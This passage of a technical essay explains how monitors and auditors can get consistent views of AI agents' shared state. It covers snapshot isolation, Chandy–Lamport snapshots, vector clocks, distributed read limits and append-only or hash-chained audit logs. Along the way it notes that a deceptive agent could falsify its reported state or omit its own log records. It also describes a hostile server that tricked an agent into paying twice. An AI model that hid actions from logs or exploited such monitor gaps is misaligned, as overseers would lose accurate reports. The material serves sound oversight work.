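Without the report, the final balances make sense because the withdrawal came before the deposit. A customer who has the report will object that the money was in savings before the withdrawal and that the bank had no reason to charge a fee.

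The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose an agent may deploy only while a freeze flag is off. It begins a transaction, reads the flag as off and prepares version 8. A manager then switches the flag on. A monitor reads that the freeze is on and version 7 is deployed, and then the agent commits version 8. The agent checked the flag but acted on an old reading. An auditor who compares the monitor's report with the final state will wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the freeze. Version 8 did go live during the freeze, so the system needs a better check at the time of commit, but the auditor has no evidence that the agent disobeyed. To tell disobedience from an old reading, the auditor needs to know which version of the flag the agent read.

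Databases can prevent the anomaly with a stricter setting, SERIALIZABLE, which allows only results that could have come from running the transactions one at a time in some order. Developers using snapshot isolation once had to analyse every pair of transactions by hand and add artificial conflicts. Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, changed the database itself to handle these anomalies. A test in an Apache code repository runs the bank example under SERIALIZABLE, and the database cancels the withdrawal when it detects the cycle. If the withdrawal runs again, it reads the 20 in savings and charges no fee.

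This lets the observer affect what it observes. Without the report, the database could have accepted the withdrawal with its fee, so reading the data changed the customer's final balance. A monitor that must not interfere can use PostgreSQL's deferrable read-only transactions, which wait for a snapshot that can't cause such a conflict. In the example, the report would wait for the withdrawal to finish and then show balances of −11 and 20.

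### Three ways to run agents on shared data

The withdrawal went wrong because time passed between reading the balances and writing the result. Language-model agents routinely spend seconds or minutes on inference between a read and a write. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) tested how well locking and snapshot isolation protect these agents, using 900 sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on three tasks. In the first, an editor and a reviewer both read and changed a document. In the second, one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out. In the third, a reporter wrote a ticket, a triager set its priority and an engineer resolved it.

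Khan counted an error if an agent read a value, another agent replaced it with a different one, and the first agent then completed its operation on the basis of the old value. The table gives the share of sessions with at least one error, with 100 sessions for each combination:

| Runtime | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Ticket triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| no protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
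| snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The unprotected rates reflect the design of the tasks, and Khan doesn't present them as estimates for real deployments. In the first task, both agents had to read the document before either could change it, so an error was unavoidable without protection. Both forms of protection achieved the zeros in that column by discarding the reviewer's change in every session.

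Khan's version of snapshot isolation is stricter than the one in most databases. Before an agent's write took effect, the runtime checked whether anything the agent had read had since changed. Ordinary snapshot isolation compares only what the transactions write, so the 0% and 3% don't apply to a team of agents that uses PostgreSQL at REPEATABLE READ. Khan used a model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of events, to confirm that accurate snapshots aren't enough. It found an error with only two agents and one value, although every read was correct at the time.

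The remaining 3% came from three triage sessions in which the triager passed along an outdated ticket. The triager wrote nothing, so the runtime skipped its check. Khan's proof that the runtime prevents these errors holds only if every operation writes something. A variant that also checks read-only operations has a proof that doesn't need this condition.

Khan's experiment didn't include a monitor, so the 3% doesn't measure how often one would report outdated values. But the effect of an outdated value depends on whether the reader uses it. Khan estimated how often a fresh value would have changed an agent's decision, and the results ranged from 0% for an agent that worked independently of the value to 100% for one whose job was to assess it, which is much closer to what a monitor does.

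The protection also covered only the shared memory. In a separate test of 700 scripted runs, some agents planned to use a tool that disappeared before they could call it. Snapshot isolation left this error at 21.1%, the same rate as without protection, because it didn't check the list of tools. Locking prevented the error but dropped 285 operations, while snapshot isolation cancelled 145.

Repeating cancelled work can add little to the cost of a session. With snapshot isolation, Khan found no difference in cost between protected and unprotected sessions, except that a more sensitive paired comparison showed protected sessions using about 8% more tokens on the planning task. When many agents competed for the same data, the extra cost was roughly proportional to the share of operations cancelled, with about one repeated generation for each cancelled operation. Locking raised the cost of ticket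 triage by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference on the other two tasks.

A monitor can apply the same check to itself. A script collects the values and their version numbers, the model spends 30 seconds on its verdict, and the script compares the numbers again before releasing the verdict. If the numbers have changed, the model starts again. If some part of the data were written to every 20 seconds, only 22% of verdicts would pass, and the model would need between four and five attempts on average. But if the verdict depends only on two rows that change once every ten minutes, the script can compare just those two, and 95% of verdicts would pass at the first attempt.

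## What can be known when the agents run on several machines?

The methods so far depend on one clock, one operating system or one database to fix the moment that a snapshot shows. Agents on several machines have no such common reference. A monitor receives information about each machine only through messages, which take an unpredictable time to arrive. If it requests the state of two machines at the same time, one request may arrive after 5 milliseconds and the other after 300. Setting both machines to record their state at noon doesn't solve the problem, because one clock reaches noon before the other.

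Reading everything twice and comparing version numbers still works over a network, but on a busy system the two rounds may never match, and the method misses messages in transit between machines. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) describes a method that always finishes and doesn't require clocks or pausing the system. It records a state that the system could have passed through, which is enough for some questions.

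### Messages on their way

In Chandy and Lamport's model, a process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. Messages travel through one-way channels, and the state of the whole system includes the messages still in those channels. This matters whenever one agent hands a task to another, because for a short time the task is in a channel and neither agent has it.

Chandy and Lamport's example has two processes that pass a single token back and forth. Suppose the processes are agents, P and Q, on different machines, and only the agent with the token may work on a certain task. The token is always with P, on its way to Q, with Q, or on its way back to P.

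An audit that queries P and then Q can count too many tokens or too few. If P reports that it has the token and then sends it to Q, and the token arrives before the audit queries Q, the audit counts two tokens. If P sends the token before being queried, and Q answers before the token arrives, the audit counts none. A supervisor who believes the count of zero may issue a new token, and then two agents really will work on the same task.

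Recording the channels as well doesn't help if the audit does it at the wrong time. If the audit records P with the token, P sends it, and the audit then records the channel with the token in it, the total is again two. Let n be the number of messages P had sent to Q when the audit recorded P, and n′ the number P had sent when it recorded the channel. Let m and m′ be the numbers Q had received when the audit recorded Q and the channel. Chandy and Lamport derive the conditions

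$$n = n', \qquad m = m', \qquad n \ge m$$

The last one means that the record must not show more messages received than sent.

The general idea is a *consistent cut*, which *A Distributed Abstraction Algorithm for Online Predicate Detection* (Chauhan, Garg and colleagues, 2013) defines as a set of events that contains every cause of each event in it. A causally consistent snapshot must meet this condition, with messages as the causal links between machines. When the audit queries P and Q directly and counts two tokens, its report breaks the condition because it includes Q's receipt of the token but not P's sending of it. The report with no tokens is a consistent cut, but the audit left out the channel. An auditor who also had a list of the messages P had sent and Q had received would find one message sent but not received, and would know the token was in the channel.

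### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

The algorithm uses a special message called a marker, which has no effect on the agents' work. It assumes that channels deliver every message unaltered, after a finite delay, and in the order in which the sender sent them. It also assumes that every process follows the rules without failing, and that a chain of channels leads from the process that starts the snapshot to every other process. The steps are as follows:

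1. Any process can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker through each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. A process that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the channel that delivered the marker as empty, and sends markers through all its own outgoing channels before any other message.
3. If a process has already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that arrived through the channel after the process recorded its state and before the marker.
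4. Once every process has received a marker through every incoming channel, the record is complete. The processes send their parts to the observer.

For the two agents, the algorithm counts one token regardless of the timing:

| Course of events | P | Channel to Q | Q | Channel to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P starts the snapshot, then sends the token | token | empty | no token | empty |
| P sends the token, then starts the snapshot | no token | empty | token | empty |
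| the same, but Q returns the token before the marker arrives | no token | empty | no token | token |
| Q starts the snapshot while the token is on its way to Q | no token | token | no token | empty |

In the first row, the marker travels ahead of the token, so Q records its state before the token arrives. An ordinary audit could have read Q's state later and counted the token twice. In the third row, Q receives the token, sends it back, and only then receives the marker. Q records that it has no token and sends its own marker after the token. P therefore receives the token before Q's marker and records the token as part of the channel's contents.

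An overseer can use the algorithm only if all the machines cooperate. A payment provider won't pass on markers, so the snapshot has to leave it out or treat its answers as ordinary messages. If two agents also communicate through a shared repository, it must take part as a separate process. The harness should do the recording, because a deceptive agent could report a false state. The assumption that messages arrive in order can also fail, for example when a task queue redelivers a message after an error. Later variants avoid this problem by labelling each message as sent before or after its sender recorded its state.

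### A recorded state that never occurred

Chandy and Lamport showed with a second example that the recorded state may differ from every state the system passed through. In a version with agents, P is idle at first and Q is working. P starts a check and sends Q a notice. Q finishes its work and sends P the result, which makes the check unnecessary, so P stops and is idle again.

Suppose P starts the snapshot at the very beginning. Its marker is slow and reaches Q only after all these events, though still ahead of the notice:

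| Moment | P | Q | On the way to Q | On the way to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | idle | working | – | – |
| after P starts its check | busy | working | notice | – |
| after Q finishes | busy | finished | notice | result |
| after P receives the result | idle | finished | notice | – |
| **recorded state** | idle | finished | – | result |

Agent P was busy the whole time the result was on its way to it, but an observer would conclude from the recorded state that P was idle while the result was in transit.

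Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through such a state. The same events could have occurred in a different order that took the system from its state when the algorithm started, through the recorded state, to its state when the algorithm ended. In the example, that order would have Q finish before P starts its check. Neither agent could have noticed the difference, because neither had yet heard from the other.

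In the proof, an event is early if it took place before its process recorded its state, and late if it took place afterwards. Suppose a late event comes immediately before an early one in the actual order. The two must belong to different processes. The early event also can't be the receipt of a message sent in the late event, because the sender would have sent a marker ahead of that message, and the receiver would have recorded its state when the marker arrived. The two events are therefore independent and can swap places without changing the state after both. Repeated swaps put all the early events first, and the state after the last early event is S*.

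The fictitious report about network access and customer credentials has the same explanation, since the reported state would have existed if the two administrators' changes had happened in the opposite order.

### Stable and passing properties

A stable property stays true once it has become true. Chandy and Lamport's examples are that a computation has ended, that a system is deadlocked, and that all tokens have disappeared. For agents, an overseer might ask whether a certain file has left the company's network, or whether all sub-agents have stopped and no messages are on their way. If y is a stable property, the theorem gives

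$$y(S_0) \Rightarrow y(S^*) \Rightarrow y(S_1)$$

If the recorded state shows that the file has left, it has left by the time the snapshot is complete, even if the recorded state as a whole never occurred. If the recorded state shows the file still inside, it was inside when the snapshot started but may have left since.

Whether a property is stable can depend on how the overseer words it. "The system is deadlocked" stops being true when someone breaks the deadlock, and "the backup has finished" stops being true when the next backup begins. Chandy and Lamport therefore number the phases of a computation and ask whether phase k has ended. An overseer can likewise ask whether the backup of 3 March has finished.

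A snapshot can't reliably show whether a passing property held. "A result is on its way to an idle agent" was true in the recorded state but never in reality. A snapshot can also miss something real, as when two agents both edit a file for a second but the recorded state shows only one of them editing it. Taking snapshots more often makes it more likely that one will catch a real violation, but each snapshot can also show a violation that never happened.

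A machine can make a property of its own state stable by permanently recording that the property has held. For example, if it counts how often the harness has switched on an agent's network access, "network access has been on at least once" stays true after the first time. This doesn't work for a combination of conditions on two machines, because neither machine can observe both.

### Vector clocks

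To judge a passing combination after the fact, a monitor has to know which events could have coincided. An ordinary timestamp is not enough when the clocks disagree. Chauhan and colleagues credit Mattern and Fidge with *vector clocks*, which record the happened-before order exactly. Each of n machines keeps a list of n counters, one for every machine, all starting at 0:

1. At each event, the machine adds 1 to its own counter and stamps the event with the whole list.
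2. It attaches the list to every message it sends.
3. When it receives a message, it first raises each of its counters to the value in the message if that value is higher, and then counts the receipt as an event.

Suppose agent 1 starts backing up a customer database, messages agent 2 to stop deleting records, and finishes the backup. Agent 2, on another machine, starts deleting old records, stops when it receives the message, and then writes a report. Agent 1's events have the stamps [1,0], [2,0] and [3,0], and agent 2's have [0,1], [2,2] and [2,3]. The first 2 in [2,2] comes from the message.

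If V(e) is the stamp of event e, and e → f means that e happened before f, then

$$e \to f \iff V(e) < V(f)$$

where "<" means that no counter in V(e) is higher than the same counter in V(f), and at least one is lower. The start of the backup, [1,0], happened before the deletions stopped, [2,2]. The end of the backup, [3,0], and the end of the deletions, [2,2], are concurrent, because each has one higher counter.

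The stamps also give a quick test for a snapshot. Let eᵢ be the last event that the snapshot includes from machine i. According to Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, the events form a valid global state exactly if, for all i and j,

$$V(e_i)[i] \ge V(e_j)[i]$$

In a consistent snapshot, no machine's stamp counts more events on machine i than the snapshot includes from machine i. A snapshot with agent 1 at [1,0] and agent 2 at [2,2] fails because agent 2 has received a message that agent 1 hasn't sent yet. A snapshot with agent 1 at [1,0] and agent 2 at [0,1] passes.

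The test can only use links that the stamps record. If agent 2 had stopped because it read a note in a shared file, and the note had no list of counters attached, the monitor would treat the two agents' events as independent. It could then report a combination that the note had ruled out.

### Possibly and definitely

Suppose a rule forbids deletions while a backup is running. Did the agents break it? Each had three events, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of their progress. The message rules out four of them. The other twelve are consistent cuts, and Chauhan and colleagues list the same twelve for an abstract run with this pattern:

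| | Agent 1 hasn't started | Backup running | Message sent, backup running | Backup finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 hasn't started** | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Deleting** | allowed | **breach** | **breach** | allowed |
| **Stopped** | impossible | impossible | allowed | allowed |
| **Report written** | impossible | impossible | allowed | allowed |

Each event moves the system one cell right or down, from the top left to the bottom right. Ten routes avoid the impossible cells, and each is a possible order of the six events. Nine of these routes pass through a breach. The tenth runs along the top row and then down the last column, so the backup finishes before the deletions begin, and the message is in transit for most of that time.

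In Cooper and Marzullo's terms, a condition *possibly* held if at least one route passes through a state where it is true, and *definitely* held if every route does. Here the agents possibly broke the rule, but not definitely. Nine of the ten routes include a breach, but the routes aren't equally likely, so the chance of a breach isn't necessarily 90%.

The answer changes if agent 1's third event is only a progress note and the backup is still running at the end. The last cell in the "Deleting" row then becomes a breach too. Every route has to leave that row through one of its last two cells, so the agents definitely broke the rule. The monitor can detect this without a full ordering of the events or any comparison of clocks.

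To detect "possibly", Cooper and Marzullo's monitor goes through the states level by level, where a state's level is the total number of events so far. It stops when it finds a state in which the condition is true. For "definitely", it keeps only the states it can reach without passing through a breach. In the first version of the example, one such state remains at every level from 2 to 6, so the events could have happened in an order with no breach. In the second version, none remains at level 4, so every possible order includes a breach.

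Cooper and Marzullo consider an error state that possibly occurred almost certain evidence of a bug, even if it didn't occur in this run. An overseer can similarly conclude that the two agents' procedure needs fixing, because nothing in their messages prevented the deletions from happening during the backup. But the result isn't evidence that the backup is damaged, or that agent 2 deleted anything while the backup was running.

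They also describe a third option, *currently*, for a monitor that needs to react while the condition still holds. Before a process does something that could make the condition false, it notifies the monitor and waits. This takes little computation, but it delays the agents, which can make the condition more or less likely to arise.

### Why detection can take too long

With n processes and up to k events in each, the number of states can reach about kⁿ, so five agents with 100 events each can produce around ten billion. Cooper and Marzullo reduce the number by having processes report only the events that could affect the condition, but this requires specifying the condition before the run begins.

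Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no monitor can check arbitrary true-or-false conditions while being exact, leaving the processes undisturbed, and finishing in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the run. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) restates this result and credits it to Garg.

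The reason is that checking whether a condition "possibly" held can require solving the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Suppose each of n machines has a switch that goes from off to on once, and the machines exchange no messages. All 2ⁿ combinations of switches are then consistent cuts, so a formula about the switches possibly held if any setting of them makes it true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem. A proposed setting is easy to check, but 40 machines have about a trillion settings, and no known method is fast in every case.

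Many of the rules an overseer cares about are much easier to check. Tekken Valapil and colleagues note that a monitor can detect conjunctive conditions in polynomial time. These join one condition per machine with "and", such as "agent 1 is running a backup and agent 2 is deleting records". To find out whether the backup and the deletion could have overlapped, the monitor only has to check that neither ended before the other began in the happened-before order.

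A monitor can also use the simple part of a condition to narrow the search for the rest. Chauhan and colleagues give an example with three processes and 28 global states. One part of the condition limits individual variables, and only six states meet those limits. The monitor then has to check the more complicated part, which combines all three variables, only in those six states.

### Clocks that agree within a bound

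Machines usually synchronise their clocks over the network, so a monitor may know the most that the clocks can differ by. This limit rules out some orders of events even when no messages link them. Tekken Valapil and colleagues describe two processes that share a resource. The first uses the resource from time 45 to 50 on its own clock, and the second from 55 to 60 on its own. If the clocks differ by less than 5, the two periods can't overlap. If they may differ by more, both processes may have used the resource at once. But if the first process sent a message at 51 and the second received it at 54, the periods didn't overlap, however wrong the clocks are.

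A monitor can therefore treat the clock bound as an additional source of happened-before links, provided it knows the right bound. Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, derived what happens when it doesn't. Their monitor looks for moments when all n machines meet a condition at once, for example when every agent is idle. In each millisecond, the condition becomes true on a machine with probability β, independently of the others, and it stays true for ℓ milliseconds. If the messages allow a combination of such periods, the probability that it also fits a clock bound of x is

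$$f(x) = \left(1-(1-\beta)^{x+\ell-1}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the monitor assumes a bound εₘ that is wider than the true bound ε, it misses nothing, but only a share f(ε)/f(εₘ) of its alarms are correct. If it assumes a narrower bound, it raises no false alarms but finds only a share f(εₘ)/f(ε) of the cases. For a true bound of 200 milliseconds, β = 0.01 and ℓ = 1, the formulas give:

| Bound the monitor assumes | False alarms, 5 machines | Missed cases, 5 machines | False alarms, 20 machines | Missed cases, 20 machines |
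|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0% | 71.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 200 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 ms | 39.5% | 0% | 90.8% | 0% |
| none (ignores the clocks) | 43.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of alarms that are false. In simulations by Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, a monitor that ignored the clocks had false-alarm rates of 43.7% and 93.5%, very close to the formula's values.

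An alarm counts as "correct" here if the events could have coincided given the true clock bound, so even the monitor in the second row can report a combination that never occurred. The simulated processes acted at random and, in most tests, independently of one another. When some processes copied the majority, the formula still fitted reasonably well after the researchers adjusted n and β. They didn't test AI agents, whose idle and busy periods may depend on one another in other ways.

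When the machines' clocks agree closely, a monitor that ignores them raises a larger share of false alarms, because the clocks then rule out more of the combinations it reports. Its alarms change from mostly false to mostly correct fairly abruptly as the true bound grows. With 100 machines that each meet the condition about once a second, 7% of alarms are correct if the true bound is 3.6 seconds, and 68% if it is 5.6 seconds. The paper gives these bounds for 50 machines, but its formula produces them for 100.

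Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues advise choosing the wider bound for rare conditions that the monitor mustn't miss, since people can investigate a few false alarms. They suggest the narrower bound for frequent conditions, because the monitor will have another chance to detect them. An overseer looking for a rare, serious breach would therefore use the wider bound and treat each alarm as a reason to investigate.

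Clocks can also greatly reduce computing time. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* gives algorithms that order events by synchronised clocks instead of messages. Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues put the worst case at about 3ᴺEN² steps for N machines with E events each, if the events on each machine are further apart than the clock error. For five machines with 100 events each, that is roughly 600,000 steps, compared with ten billion for the search through all the states.

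### What a read across several servers can't have

If agents keep their shared data in a database spread across several servers, the database can coordinate the reads for the monitor. Lu, Hodsdon and colleagues (2016), in *The SNOW Theorem and Latency-Optimal Read-Only Transactions*, proved a limit on how well it can do this. They considered four desirable properties:

- **S, strict serializability:** all transactions appear to run one at a time, and one that begins after another has finished also comes later in that order. A read therefore never returns an outdated state.
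- **N, non-blocking:** each server answers a read at once, without waiting for a lock or for another machine.
- **O, one response:** the reader sends each server one request and gets back one version of each value.
- **W, write transactions:** other programs can update data on several servers in one transaction while the read is in progress.

No method can guarantee all four. Suppose one server stores the approved version A, another stores the deployed version D, and an agent changes both from 7 to 8 in one transaction. Each server must switch from answering 7 to answering 8 at some moment. Since messages can take any length of time, the monitor's request for A can arrive before the first server switches, and its request for D can arrive after the second server has switched. If both servers must answer immediately and only once, the monitor gets 7 for A and 8 for D, a state that never existed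 as far as the database's transactions are concerned. Lu and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when message delays and clock errors have limits, because a server could use those limits only by waiting.

A system can have any three of the properties. Without N, a server can hold back its answer until conflicting writes have finished. Without S, the monitor can get a quick and consistent answer that may be slightly out of date. Without W, agents can't update several servers in one transaction. Without O, the monitor can ask again or receive several versions of a value. Lu and colleagues gave the database Eiger as an example of this last option, but *SNOW Revisited* (Konwar, Lloyd and colleagues, 2021) found that Eiger isn't always strictly serializable. The paper also presents two methods that are. One takes two rounds of requests, and the other takes one round but can return as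 many versions of a value as there are write transactions in progress.

The theorem matters most to websites, where one page may depend on thousands of reads and every delay is noticeable. A monitor that checks once a minute has plenty of time for a second round of requests, so it doesn't have to accept mixed or outdated values. The choice is harder for a monitor that must approve each tool call, because its reading time delays every action the agent takes.

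Konwar and colleagues also found that the four properties are impossible together with at least two readers and one writer, but possible with a single reader if the writers can send messages directly to that reader. A lone monitor could meet these conditions if no other program read the data in such transactions and the agents' harnesses notified the monitor of every write. The monitor would then depend on the harnesses to leave no write out.

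## Does an append-only log remove the problem?

An append-only log prevents read skew if it contains every change, in the order the changes took effect. Programs add entries to the end of such a log and never change or delete old ones, so an observer can work out the state at any point from the entries before it, without reading several changing values at once. Many logs of agents' work omit some changes or record them out of order.

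In the approval example, files A (approved version) and D (deployed version) both start at 7, and the update adds two entries:

1. A changes from 7 to 8.
2. D changes from 7 to 8.

An observer who stops replaying the log before the first of the two entries gets 7/7, one who stops between them gets 8/7, and one who replays both gets 8/8. No stopping point gives the impossible 7/8. Even if the replay takes half an hour while the agent keeps working, the result is the same, because new entries come after the stopping point.

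In general, let s₀ be the starting state, eₙ the nth entry and f the rule for applying an entry to a state. Then

$$s_n = f(s_{n-1}, e_n)$$

If the log is complete and in the right order, sₙ was the true state from the nth change until the next one. The auditor can then replay the log to get a point-in-time snapshot for any moment they choose.

### Replaying Springdrift's files

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps an agent running for weeks and rebuilds its state from ten append-only stores of facts, tasks, emails and other records. To change a fact, the system adds a record, and it works out the current value by replaying the records in time order. It also logs every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation, and links each one to the message or scheduled job that started the work.

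Brady used these logs to reconstruct, without access to the running system, 56 seconds of the agent's work, with six model calls and five tool calls. Storage wasn't an obstacle, since 23 days of work for one operator produced 24,035 log entries and 41.3 MB of files.

Read skew can return when an auditor copies the stores, because they are separate. If the auditor copies the tasks at second 0 and the emails at second 7, the copy may contain an email but not the task that led to it. The auditor can fix this by choosing a cut-off time before the first copy and ignoring all later records. This works only if every record from before the cut-off has reached its file. Springdrift writes its summary of each piece of work after the agent replies, so a copy made just after the reply may lack it.

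A replay may also have to use the original date. Springdrift halves a fact's confidence score every 30 days, and it calculates the current score each time the fact is read. A fact stored with a score of 0.8 has 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. An auditor who replays the log on day 60 to find the score on day 30 will get 0.2 instead of 0.4, unless the calculation uses the day 30 date.

The complete files can also contain more than the agent had available. By default, Springdrift loads at most 30 days of records into its search index when it starts, so an older warning may still be on disk without the agent being able to find it.

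The append-only rule also doesn't ensure that the software writes every entry correctly. During the deployment, the agent noticed that its totals didn't match the records of individual cycles, and its report matched a real bug in the logging. It also found that a tool let sub-agents insert text into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. The text was in the record, but nothing distinguished it from the operator's own messages, so an auditor could have attributed a sub-agent's instruction to the operator.

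### Adding up changes or running the agent again

An auditor can replay a log without a language model by applying the recorded changes. Some systems can also run the agent's program again, but a model may respond differently to the same request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) solves this by storing every response from a model or tool, along with a hash of the request (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents). When the program makes the same request during a replay, it gets the stored response.

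The system also has a strict mode, which compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. This can detect, for example, that part of the program behaved differently because it read the computer's clock. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulator for generating test data, saves the full state at every step as well as the events, so an auditor can compare the replayed state with the saved one.

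*ESAA* (2026) used replay and hash checks in two software projects. The larger project had four agents working at once, 50 tasks and 86 events, and the replay reproduced the stored state. This shows that replaying the log gives the same result each time, but not that the log is complete. If a background process edits a configuration file without adding a log entry, every replay will leave out the edit.

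Part of the state may also be outside the log by design. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for building coding agents. The toolkit combines an append-only log with fields that the program can overwrite, such as the policy on when the agent needs confirmation. It has a type of event for changes to these fields. An auditor who wants to know which policy applied to last week's deployment needs those events, because the field contains only the latest policy.

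### When entries arrive in the wrong order

If several programs write to a log, something has to determine the order of the entries. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, only one component can add entries. Everything else, including finished tools and incoming messages, sends a signal to that component's queue. This makes the order of the log unambiguous, but entries appear in the order the component handled the signals, which can differ from the order in which the changes happened.

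Suppose an agent makes two tool calls in parallel, and both write to the same configuration file:

| | Starts | Changes the file | Returns its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | second 0 | second 2 | second 9 |
| Call 2 | second 1 | second 5 | second 6 |

The file ends up with the content from call 2. If the harness logs each call when its result arrives, call 1 comes last in the log, and replaying the log gives the file the wrong content. Logging each call at its start would give the right order here. But if call 1 had changed the file at second 8, the file would have ended up with call 1's content, and logging at the start would have given the wrong order.

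The harness can log when each call starts and finishes. If call A finished before call B started, A changed the file before B did. If they overlap, either order is possible, and five calls that all overlap could have taken effect in 120 different orders. Springdrift runs sub-agents in parallel and collects their results in any order, so the order of the results isn't enough to reconstruct the order of their changes.

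The order of calls can matter even when they change different things. An agent that loses network access and then receives customer credentials never has both, but a replay in the opposite order shows it having both at once. The service or filesystem that makes the changes can establish their order by numbering each one as it takes effect, and the harness can copy that number into the log.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The draft, still a work in progress, requires the records in a session to form a single chain and gives each parallel path its own session. This makes the order within each path clear, but an auditor comparing two paths still needs timestamps or, where the clocks are unreliable, vector clocks.

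Entries can also arrive late. Suppose a manager approves version 8 at second 1, but the entry doesn't reach the log until second 7. The agent deploys the version at second 6, and the deployment entry arrives at once. An observer who replays the log between seconds 6 and 7 gets 7/8, the same impossible state as the observer who read the files directly. Sorting the entries by event time doesn't help until the approval entry has arrived.

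If no entry takes longer than δ to arrive, an observer at time t can safely replay all events up to t − δ, provided the clocks agree. Knowing only the average delay isn't enough, because some entries can take much longer. With exponentially distributed delays averaging 5 seconds, about 0.25% of entries are still missing after 30 seconds. A team that sends its logs through a tracing or cloud logging service therefore needs to know whether the service preserves the order of events and guarantees a maximum delay.

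### The gap between an action and its entry

Even with a single agent that makes one call at a time, the log can disagree with the outside world. If the harness makes a payment and crashes before logging it, the log omits a payment that happened. If it logs the payment first and crashes before making it, the log records a payment that never happened.

Wu and colleagues used this gap to make an agent pay an invoice twice. A user approved the payment, and LangGraph saved the approval in a checkpoint. The agent then paid and asked a server the attacker controlled for the receipt. The server returned an error, so the step never finished and LangGraph didn't save a record of the payment. When the agent resumed from the checkpoint, the invoice still appeared unpaid, so the agent paid again.

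To find out whether a different order would help, they built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to resources. Each workflow had one version that acted before saving its progress and another that saved first. The researchers caused a failure between the two steps in every run and resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted an error if the agent repeated an action or skipped one that had never happened:

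| Action | Workflows | Errors when acting first | Errors when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| **Total** | **96** | **90** | **93** |

The test used checkpoints, but a log has the same gap between acting and saving. The results show that reversing the order replaces one error with another, since acting first can lead to a second payment and saving first can leave an invoice unpaid. Every run included a failure at the worst moment, so the results don't show how often such errors happen in normal use.

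The order still matters to an auditor, because it determines what a missing entry means:

| What the auditor finds | If the harness acts first | If the harness logs first |
|---|---|---|
| An entry | the action happened | the action may not have happened |
| No entry | the action may have happened | the action didn't happen |

The table assumes that the agent can act only through the harness and that nobody has altered the log. A harness that makes an entry before and after the action gives the auditor more information. Two entries mean the action finished, and no entries mean it never started. If only the first entry exists, the auditor has to ask the payment provider what happened.

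Sharif's draft requires one record before a high-risk system changes something outside itself and another after. In the first record, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to go ahead. An auditor who counts all the "success" records will therefore count each completed payment twice and may also count a payment that never took place.

Wu and colleagues recommend transactions, durable records of outside actions, or *idempotency*, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, the harness can give each payment a unique number, and the provider carries out only one payment per number, so the harness can safely resend the request after a crash. If the log and the data are in the same database, the harness can avoid the gap by changing both in one transaction. It can't do this with a payment provider or an email that has already gone out.

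The log can be briefly wrong even without a crash. Suppose a hosting service deploys a version immediately but takes two seconds to confirm it, and the harness logs the deployment only after the confirmation. If the agent deploys six times a minute and the deployments don't overlap, the log is out of date 20% of the time. An observer who combines the replayed approvals with a direct reading of the hosting service can then get read skew again.

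### What does a hash chain prove?

Many proposed audit logs use a *hash chain* to reveal tampering. Each record contains a hash of the complete record before it. In Sharif's draft, this is

$$\text{prev\_hash}(N) = \text{SHA-256}(\text{record}(N-1))$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and the software first puts the record into a fixed text format. If someone changes record 5, its hash no longer matches the one in record 6.

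Someone who controls the whole log could change a record and recalculate all the later hashes. To detect this, an auditor needs digital signatures or a copy of the final hash stored where the attacker can't reach it. Removing the last few records also leaves a valid chain, so the draft recommends ending each session with a record that contains the total number of records, and treats a session without one as abnormal.

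A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If an agent deletes a file and nobody records the deletion, the chain still verifies. Sharif warns that an agent that keeps its own log could leave out records without anyone outside noticing. The draft recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, for systems that need a higher level of trust. But a gateway can't record actions that bypass it. Shah and Kathrotia treat unlogged side channels as an unsolved problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events.

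The chain confirms the order of the records, which may differ from the order of the events. For example, a record of call 2 followed by a record of call 1 forms a valid chain even if call 1 changed the file first.

A tamper-evident log may not be suitable for replay. To protect privacy, Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores their hashes instead. An auditor who already has a command can check that it matches the hash, but can't work out from the hash that the command set D to 8. Anyone who wants to replay the changes has to keep the original data in a separate system and link it to the records.

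### Missing approvals and timestamps

An auditor checking whether an agent had permission to act needs a record of the permission as well as the action. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, looked for such information in recorded runs from three collections of agent tests. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of the calls but had no real timestamps.

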